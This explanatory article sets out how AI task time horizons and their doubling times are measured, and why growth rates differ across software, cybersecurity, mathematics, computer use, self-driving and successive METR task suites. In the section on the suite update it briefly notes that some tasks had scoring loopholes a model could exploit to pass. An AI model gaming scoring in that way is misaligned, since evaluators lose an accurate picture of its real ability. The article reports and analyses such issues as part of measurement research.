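# Why measured growth rates of AI task horizons differ across domains and task suites

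## What a time horizon and its doubling time measure

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length means the time a person with the relevant skills needs. The probability is 50% unless stated otherwise, so a model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 to compare models released years apart on one scale, hours of human work. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this because the best models soon solve nearly everything in a given benchmark, and a score of 60% on one set of problems has no clear relation to a score of 60% on another.

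Most of the interest has been in how fast the horizon grows, which researchers express as a doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon of the best models doubles. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which takes the figure from the technology news site The Information. Estimates for other kinds of work and other task suites range from under three months to well over a year.

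A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year and 11-fold in two, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold in two. The same series of steps produces all of these figures, and a different choice at almost any step can change the result.

### How METR measures a horizon

Measuring a time horizon starts with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from lookups that take a person about a minute to projects that take around 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine learning research problems designed to take an expert about eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66 itself. These are single steps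 of software work that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files most likely holds a password. The team needed them because the early models failed everything longer than a minute. GPT-3, from 2020, scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, so the team could not have given it a horizon without the shorter tasks.

METR (2026) replaced that suite, now known as TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, in January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost all of it. TH2 followed in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

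Next, people do the tasks while being timed, and METR calls each attempt a baseline. For most HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, discarded the failed attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours; the ordinary average is two and a half.) For 21 tasks, the team had to estimate the times itself. In RE-Bench, people had worked towards the best score they could reach, so the team fixed the human time at eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark.

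The models then attempt the same tasks. Each model works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and instructions and helps manage its memory. A program scores the result, and the researchers convert every score to success or failure. Since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task. They also gave less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so four variants of a crossword puzzle count as much as two unrelated tasks.

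This produces a list of human times for each model, each paired with a success rate. Success falls fairly regularly as human time rises. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. This regularity justifies using human time as a stand-in for difficulty.

### The success curve

To reduce a model's success rates to a single number, METR fits a success curve, which gives the model's chance of success at each human time. The curve is easiest to write in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0.

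The fitted curve is a straight line in these units:

log-odds of success = slope × (log₂ of the horizon − log₂ of the human time)

The difference in brackets is the number of doublings between the task's human time and the horizon. The slope is how much the log-odds of success fall each time human time doubles. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back into a probability, which bends the straight line into the S-shaped logistic curve. For each model, the horizon and slope are chosen to best match the observed successes and failures.

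Take a model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. (A slope near 0.6 is roughly what Kwa and colleagues' data imply, because they found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons.) A one-hour task lies two doublings below the horizon, so the log-odds are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, the odds are e^1.2 or about 3.3, and the chance of success is 3.3 / 4.3, about 77%. The other cases follow in the same way:

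| Human time of the task | Distance from the horizon | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 doublings below | +1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | none | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings above | −1.2 | 23% |

This model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It fails nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks and still solves nearly a quarter of 16-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon also improves success on a task of a given length only modestly. If the next model has an eight-hour horizon and the same slope, its chance of solving a four-hour task is about 65%, compared with 50% for the current model.

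At a model's 50% horizon, much of the uncertainty about whether it will succeed comes from which task it is given. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. A suite that happens to contain more of the tasks a model always solves will therefore give a longer horizon.

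The straight line also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, whether from three minutes to six or from three hours to six. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because a doubling time measures growth in human time, it can be short when models move through a range where difficulty hardly rises, even if their ability improves only modestly.

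### From horizons to a doubling time

The researchers plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon grows exponentially. If the line rises by *b* doublings a year, the doubling time is 12/*b* months, so a rise of 1.7 doublings a year gives a doubling time of about seven months.

Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes. The doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They calculated the interval by repeating the analysis on 10,000 random resamplings of the task families, tasks and runs. The later conference version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon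 of around 110 minutes, and kept the doubling time estimate of about seven months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, far outside that interval. The two results can both be sound, because resampling measures how much the estimate depends on chance within one suite and one set of models, not how it would change with a different suite or later models. Kwa and colleagues' own estimates vary widely. When they left out the short actions and used only models from 2023 onwards, the doubling time was 191 days, close to the long-run figure. With models from 2024 alone it fell to 104 days, though on few data points. For the same period, they got about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repairs to open-source software. The same team and method therefore produced rates that differ by a factor of about three without a change of domain.

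### Level and growth rate

An error in the length of the time horizon at a given date need not affect its measured growth rate, or vice versa. If the people METR hired had all worked at half their actual speed, every human completion time would have doubled, and so would every horizon, but the doubling time would have stayed the same.

When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The measured time horizon therefore depends heavily on whose times are used, but the doubling time is unaffected if contractors are slower by the same factor on short tasks as on long ones.

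If the ratio of estimated to actual task time differs between short and long tasks, the measured growth rate changes. Say the best model has a horizon of 15 minutes one year and an hour the next. The horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, so the doubling time is six months. But if the 15-minute tasks really take people half an hour and the one-hour tasks are timed correctly, the horizon has doubled only once, and the doubling time is 12 months. Kwa and colleagues suspect a similar error in their SWE-bench Verified result. Annotators estimated the human times for those tasks, and their estimates fell short of measured times mainly on the easiest ones. That lowered the horizons of the weaker, earlier models and made the trend line too steep.

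METR's estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain than its estimate of the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kwa and colleagues explain that the trend is more certain because, if a suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, all the models' horizons are overestimated together and the slope of the trend stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final figures. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

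That factor equals about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months, or about four months if it is 3.6 months. As its author acknowledges, the reanalysis does not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the error would grow with task length and the doubling time could change. The reanalysis also checked only one suite's timings, so its result may not apply to other suites.

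### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete, using the time the task takes a human as the measure of difficulty. Despite the name, it does not measure how long the system can work unattended. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in a fraction of that time, or run for days without solving it.

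A long series of short tasks does not add up to a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job, or that it can do half of all jobs. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. METR gives several reasons why horizons don't carry over directly to jobs. The human times come from people new to the task, who are closer to a freelance contractor in the first week than to an employee who knows the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine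 learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and looser standards of success.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this last difference. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as scarce resources or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. On HCAST, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Progress over time, though, was similar on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025. Because the suite contained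 nothing as messy as writing a research paper, this result provides little evidence about progress on work of that kind.

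## Growth rates measured in different domains

Even within software, the measured growth rate depends on the period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the horizon of the best models on TH1.1 doubled every 196 days (6.4 months) from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223 days, but every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the long-run figure combines two suites because METR did not run the models from before 2023 on the new tasks and carried over their TH1 horizons. The doubling time of about 3.6 months that Faisal reported after Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements is just above the lower bound of the interval since 2023.

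### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

The widest comparison with other kinds of work is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading AI systems and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people, and it collected no new human baselines. The benchmarks included science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH and a mock version of the AIME, an American school exam), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), and the use of ordinary software and websites (OSWorld and WebArena). The driving data came from Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system.

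The human times are much rougher than those for METR's own suite. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the comparison, timed himself on 28 MATH problems and solved 24. For LiveCodeBench, he used 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard, based on how long such problems had typically taken him when preparing for job interviews. The AIME gives students 180 minutes for 15 questions, and Kwa estimated how they should divide that time. GPQA Diamond came with time estimates from two experts per question. For OSWorld, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations.

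METR also lengthened some of these times to account for people who fail. If a task takes two minutes and 72% of people succeed, as on OSWorld, the expected total time for people to try it one after another until someone succeeds is 2 / 0.72, or about 2.8 minutes. METR made this correction for OSWorld, MATH and the AIME but not for its own software suite, where many people had failed for reasons that do not apply to AI. It acknowledges that software horizons may look short by comparison.

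Fitting a success curve for an AI model normally requires results for individual tasks, or at least for groups of easier and harder ones. Most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. In those cases METR fixed the slope at 0.6, the average on its software suite, and searched for the horizon at which the curve would predict the observed score.

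Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people one, four and 16 minutes. If a model has a four-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, its chances of success are 77%, 50% and 23%, so it scores 50% overall. With a 16-minute horizon, the chances are 92%, 77% and 50%, and the overall score is 73%. A rise from 50% to 73% therefore corresponds to two doublings of the horizon. METR also allowed for guessing on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing, so the fitted curve runs from 25% to 100%.

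To find the trend, METR kept only the models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model and connected them with straight line segments. It then measured the doubling time over the part of the line where horizons fell within the benchmark's range of task lengths, so that the rate would depend less on extrapolation.

In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. These rates amount to fourfold to 64-fold growth per year. METR's suite fell in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months since 2024.

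Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but had grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that people score about 73% on OSWorld, with a median time of 112 seconds, and that the best AI system at the time scored 42.5%. With METR's assumed slope, that score implies a horizon of between one and two minutes. METR describes computer use as about two years behind the other domains. This is consistent with a 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling.

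Tesla's system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR left video questions out of the main comparison because longer videos were barely harder for the models. Growth did not clearly fall below an exponential trend in any of the domains METR examined.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

METR tested its shortcut on benchmarks for which it also had detailed results. On its own software suite, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. It was less accurate for growth rates on other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, so a given rise in the score represents less growth in the horizon than the shortcut estimates. In the example above, if the true slope were 1.2, the rise from 50% to 73% would be about 1.5 doublings instead of two. On science questions, the slope became shallower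 for the best models, and the shortcut again overstated growth. The rougher AIME data also gave a faster rate than Epoch AI's question-by-question results, probably because they lacked some models from early 2024.

In all three cases, the less detailed data made growth look faster. METR's estimate for computer use also relies on less detailed data, and METR says it would still like task-by-task results for OSWorld and WebArena. The evidence that computer use is improving at a similar rate to software is therefore much weaker than the evidence that its horizon is far shorter.

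Some growth rates changed considerably between *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of the comparison, and the final version. The preliminary version found that horizons in competition mathematics had grown about 50-fold in a year, a doubling time of 2.1 months. After METR switched to question-level data and corrected for human failures, the doubling time was about three months. Tesla's horizon had grown sixfold in three years in the preliminary version, a doubling time of 14 months, compared with 20 months in the final version. The first chart also contained a unit error that made the video horizons 60 times too long.

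METR names other weaknesses in the comparison. Leaderboards omit some strong models, and different entries use different scaffolds, so part of an apparent trend may come from how people ran the AI. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Both would bias the comparison towards fast-moving domains. The comparison includes almost nothing from law, finance, or management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

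### Self-driving

For its driving estimate, METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on a one-hour task and did not use a success curve. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving and the person takes over. The data came from a website that combines user surveys with records from two tracking apps. METR converted miles into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and weighted the two equally.

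If disengagements happen at a constant rate, once every *k* minutes on average, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). This chance falls to 50% when *t* is *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. A system that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. The horizon doubles whenever the rate of disengagements halves.

The difference in method does not obviously explain the slow rate. Doubling the driving horizon roughly halves the chance of failure on a short trip. On software tasks with a slope of 0.6, a doubling divides the odds of failure on a given task by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A doubling therefore improves reliability by a similar amount in both domains, but it took Tesla about five times as long.

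A long drive may not be a long task in METR's sense, because if the failure rate is constant, a two-hour drive is much the same as two one-hour drives. The Tesla figure is closer to a trend in reliability than in the complexity of the tasks the system can manage.

The data also cover only Tesla, and METR thinks that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, is probably far ahead. Waymo does not publish the records METR would need. *Cross-domain time horizon* mentions a claimed rate of one disengagement per 17,000 miles, which would mean hundreds of hours of driving, but treats the number as unreliable without a definition of what it counts. Tesla owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well. If they try it on harder roads as it improves, the recorded trend will understate its progress.

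### Cybersecurity

Researchers have measured cyber horizons several times, so estimates can be compared within a single domain. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. Across about five years of models, the horizon doubled roughly every five months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. The human times were estimates, many of them based on the fastest team's time in a competition. Those times are shorter than a typical expert's, and Peters thinks this may help explain why the horizon was so much shorter than METR's. Peters also notes in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that the models had only a single attempt.

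A later study by Lyptus Research involved ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours. According to Peters's grant page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Lyptus grew out of the earlier work, so the two studies are not fully independent.

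The two levels also show why a growth rate should come from a single suite. Going from six minutes to three hours is a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings. The six-minute estimate dates from June 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so joining the two would give a doubling time of about 1.6 months. The doubling time within the Lyptus study was 5.7 months. Most of the apparent jump must come from changes in the tasks, the human times and how the models ran.

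The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own suite of cyber tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI measures the horizon at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

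Three months earlier, however, AISI's estimate had been eight months. Removing a model from an existing trend shows how much the trend depends on that model, but not how the next few releases will change it. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI cannot say by how much, because only six of its tasks take eight hours or more and none takes longer than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI does not yet know whether the two models mark a new, faster trend.

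AISI also calculated the software doubling time from METR's data for the same threshold and roughly the same period. It was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 with it. This is the closest like-for-like comparison between two domains, and their doubling times differ only slightly.

### Mathematics, machine learning and computer use since 2025

Recent measurements in mathematics still show fast growth. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares AI systems with strong human solvers on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. The best models' 50% horizon doubled about every 75 days. This figure excludes systems that use agentic scaffolds, so it reflects changes in the models more than in the software around them. Among the problems that AI systems could solve, their relative speed advantage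 over people was larger on those that took people longer.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a separate estimate for machine learning, based on 17 unusual problems and ten successive leading models from June 2023 to February 2026. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). Four language models estimated the human times, which no one measured, and their estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. When the benchmark's author adjusted these estimates to match the author's own for three of the tasks, the horizons became three to eight times shorter, but the doubling time rose only to 5.7 months.

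Newer evidence suggests that a time horizon may not describe computer use well. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has much longer tasks than the original benchmark, each timed by two annotators. Of the tasks that take a skilled user less than 30 minutes, 11% were easy for AI agents and 44% were hard. Agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer, but their success was less closely related to human time, partly because reading the screen and operating the controls are difficult even in a short task. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends from software transfer only partially to computer use.

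### Which differences exceed the uncertainty

The table compares the main estimates. Levels are 50% horizons unless marked otherwise. Bracketed ranges are 95% intervals, except for AISI's, which shows the effect of leaving out one model.

| Domain | Study | Period | Level | Doubling time | Source of human times | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR, TH1.1 | Since 2023 | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.3 months (3.5–5.3) | Mostly timed professionals | Strongest, though the suite is nearly saturated |
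| Machine learning | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | June 2023 to February 2026 | About 38 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.8 months (3.8–5.8) | Language models' estimates | Moderate for the rate, poor for the level |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months (4.1–5.0) | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts | Good until the newest models saturated the suite |
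| Cybersecurity | Lyptus, via The Decoder | Since 2024 | About 3 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5.7 months | Ten professionals took part | Moderate |
| Cybersecurity | Peters | About five years to mid-2025 | 6 minutes | About 5 months | Estimates, many from fastest teams | Weak |
| Competition mathematics | METR, mock AIME | To 2025 | Roughly 50–200 minutes | About 3 months | One researcher's estimates | Moderate for the rate |
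| Mathematical programming | *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* | To 2026 | – | About 2.5 months | Strong solvers | Moderate |
| Science questions | METR, GPQA Diamond | To 2025 | About 110 minutes (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Within 2–6 months | Two experts' estimates per question | Weak once saturated |
| Computer use | METR, OSWorld | To 2025 | One to two minutes | Similar to software | Recorded demonstrations | Good for the gap in level, weak for the rate |
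| Self-driving | METR, Tesla | To 2025 | Roughly that of software in 2025 | About 20 months | Driving time between disengagements | Different measure, one company |

Task horizons for computer use and software differ 40-fold. The known errors are too small to explain this gap, even if the 2.3-fold error in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is combined with a twofold error from METR's shortcut.

Horizon lengths also vary widely for a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about three hours in the Lyptus cyber study, 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 38 hours on WeirdML, a 13-fold range. The corresponding doubling times are 5.7, 4.3 and 4.8 months, respectively. Some of the range in horizon lengths reflects WeirdML's poor data on human completion times, but the comparison shows that growth rates may be roughly similar across domains and suites even when horizon lengths differ widely.

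Since late 2024, the growth rate in cybersecurity has not clearly differed from that in software. METR's doubling time, which AISI calculates as 4.2 months, falls within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI obtained for cybersecurity by leaving out single models. The long-run comparison is less clear. Lyptus's doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 is well above METR's interval of 5.3 to 7.3 months, which would suggest that cybersecurity progressed more slowly before 2024. But an earlier study by Peters found a doubling time of about five months over most of the same period, so the cybersecurity estimates differ from each other by nearly as much as they might differ from software.

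AI time horizons have probably grown faster in mathematics than on METR's software suite. Two mathematical problem sets, with human times from different sources, gave doubling times of 2.5 and three months, both below METR's interval for the period since 2023. But growth rates vary at least as much within software. The shorter of the two mathematical doubling times, 75 days on Project Euler, is no shorter than Kwa and colleagues' result for SWE-bench Verified, even allowing that the SWE-bench result probably overstates the growth rate somewhat. The mathematical results also come from self-contained problems with short answers, so they are weak evidence of the growth rate on long research projects.

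Tesla's doubling time is the only one clearly outside the range for software. Even the preliminary figure of 14 months is more than three times METR's estimate for the period since 2023 and nearly twice the upper end of METR's long-run interval. This is good evidence that Tesla's system improved slowly between about 2022 and 2025, but much weaker evidence about self-driving as a whole, because the data don't include the leading company.

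### Lagging at the same rate and growing more slowly

A domain can have a short horizon because it started later or because it grows more slowly, and the consequences are very different. Take three domains with round numbers close to METR's 2025 estimates. Software has a horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every four months. Computer use has a horizon of two minutes that also doubles every four months, and driving has a horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every 20 months. If these rates continued for two years, the horizons would be:

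| Domain | At the start | After two years | Software's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 107 hours | – |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 2.1 hours | 50-fold, as at the start |
| Driving | 100 minutes | 3.8 hours | 28-fold, from none |

Computer use reaches each horizon length about 23 months after software, and this lag stays the same for as long as the trend lasts. Driving falls another 16 months behind software with each doubling of the horizon. Computer use would overtake driving after about 28 months, despite starting with a horizon one-fiftieth as long.

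Telling these cases apart requires results for successive models on the same tasks, because a two-minute horizon measured at one date could belong to a domain two years behind or to one that will take decades to catch up. Small errors in the rate also matter. If the computer-use horizon actually doubled every six months, it would double four times in two years instead of six, and software's lead would grow from 50-fold to 200-fold. METR's data for computer use are too rough to rule this out.

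Gaps between domains can also narrow. One reader of *Cross-domain time horizon* pointed out that domains with shorter horizons at the start had mostly grown faster, which would fit with catching up. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether this is general. Lags can also last for many years. A chess program surpassed the best human players in 1997, but a Go program did not do so until 2016. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days, though the conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative.

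A lagging domain's early growth rate may also be a poor guide to its later rate. In 2025 the horizon for computer use was about two minutes. Fithian found that the difficulty of software tasks barely changes with their length between two and 30 minutes. If computer use followed the same pattern, its horizon would lengthen quickly up to half an hour and more slowly afterwards. But many OSWorld 2.0 tasks under 30 minutes remain hard for AI, which suggests that the pattern may not hold for computer use.

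## Choosing the tasks in a suite

Changing the tasks in a suite can considerably change the measured growth rate, even if the domain stays the same. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Both suites cover the same kinds of work, and METR fitted the two trends to mostly the same models.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

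METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks, changing their definition, human time or both. If all the revised tasks came from TH1, only 102 tasks carried over unchanged, less than half of the new suite. The added tasks came from HCAST and passed METR's quality checks only after the original paper. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing instructions, scoring errors, or scoring loopholes that a model could exploit to pass.

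TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The additional long tasks made estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But at least 42 of the 73 added tasks were shorter than eight hours, so the update also changed the part of the suite that matters most for weaker models.

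METR ran 14 of its 33 earlier models again. The table shows how the 50% horizons of some of them changed.

| Model | Release | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
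| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Older models had shorter horizons on TH1.1 than on TH1, and newer models had longer ones, which made the trend line steeper. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on TH1, or 4.7 doublings, and 61 times as long on TH1.1, or 5.9 doublings. OpenAI released the two models 877 days apart, so a line through these two points gives a doubling time of nearly 190 days on TH1 and nearly 150 on TH1.1. The TH1.1 doubling time is about 21% shorter, the same reduction as in METR's fit to all the models.

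The choice of suite can also create or remove apparent progress, as it does for the two versions of GPT-4. The later version's horizon was 57% longer than the first version's on TH1, but the two horizons were almost equal on TH1.1.

Horizons of a few minutes are probably easy to shift in this way. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length in that range, so a small change in a model's success rate there can correspond to a large change in its horizon.

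METR switched to different evaluation software at the same time, which explains some of the changes. On the TH1 tasks, for example, GPT-4o's horizon fell from about nine minutes to six after the switch. But METR attributes only a small share of the overall shift to the software. The switch can't explain the first GPT-4's 35% drop, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with the old software.

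### Why recent growth rates changed most

The effect of the new tasks depended heavily on the period. The table gives METR's doubling times, with 95% intervals where available, and the equivalent doublings per year.

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with TH1 horizons for the earliest models | 1.9 on both |
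| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 2.2, then 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3.4, then 4.1 |

The rate since 2019 stayed the same partly because both trends start from the same early points. The middle points moved down and the last ones moved up, so the trend became slightly less straight but no steeper overall.

A given error also affects the growth rate less when the rate is measured over a longer period. Changing the tasks added about 1.3 doublings to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released 2.4 years apart. That raised the measured growth rate by about half a doubling a year. Over six years, the same change would have raised it by about a fifth of a doubling a year. Growth rates for the last year or two, which forecasters often care about most, are therefore especially sensitive to the choice of tasks.

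METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It describes this as a natural result of updating the suite "without having a rigid selection criteria". A suite is meant to represent a task distribution, which is the population of tasks of interest with a weight for each kind. METR had described its original suite as capturing skills needed for research or software engineering, but that description didn't specify how many debugging, hacking or model-training tasks there should be at each length. The mix depended partly on which tasks were ready.

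TH1.1 is probably the better suite, since it has more long tasks and fewer faulty ones. The difference between 165 and 131 days is less likely to be chance than the intervals alone would indicate. The new estimate falls just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR notes that this interval covers the results that might come from an entirely new set of tasks. TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks, so their estimates should be closer together than those from two unrelated suites. The 21% change is also more than twice as large as any that ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human times within one suite.

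A change of suite is easy to mistake for a change in AI progress. TH1 gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, which is tenfold growth a year. TH1.1 gives 89 days for the same period, or about 17-fold growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on TH1.1, described the faster estimates as the most relevant news in the update and put current growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. That increase was visible before the update and came from looking at newer models.

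### Too few tasks near the horizon

During 2025, the horizon of the best models rose from about one hour to nearly five. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, pointed out that TH1 had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, and argued that forecasts of AI progress, research priorities and possibly investment decisions were based on far too little data.

Only six of those tasks took between two and four hours, and most of the six were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours but none that took two to four, and its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking skills for safety reasons. If this speculation is right, the model's horizon partly reflected the subject of a few tasks rather than their length.

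With six tasks, each one counts for about 17 percentage points of the success rate. Doubling the horizon should add about 15 points near the 50% mark, so solving one more task changes the success rate slightly more than a doubling should. The fitted horizon would not double, because the curve also depends on the rest of the suite, but a few successes can still move it noticeably.

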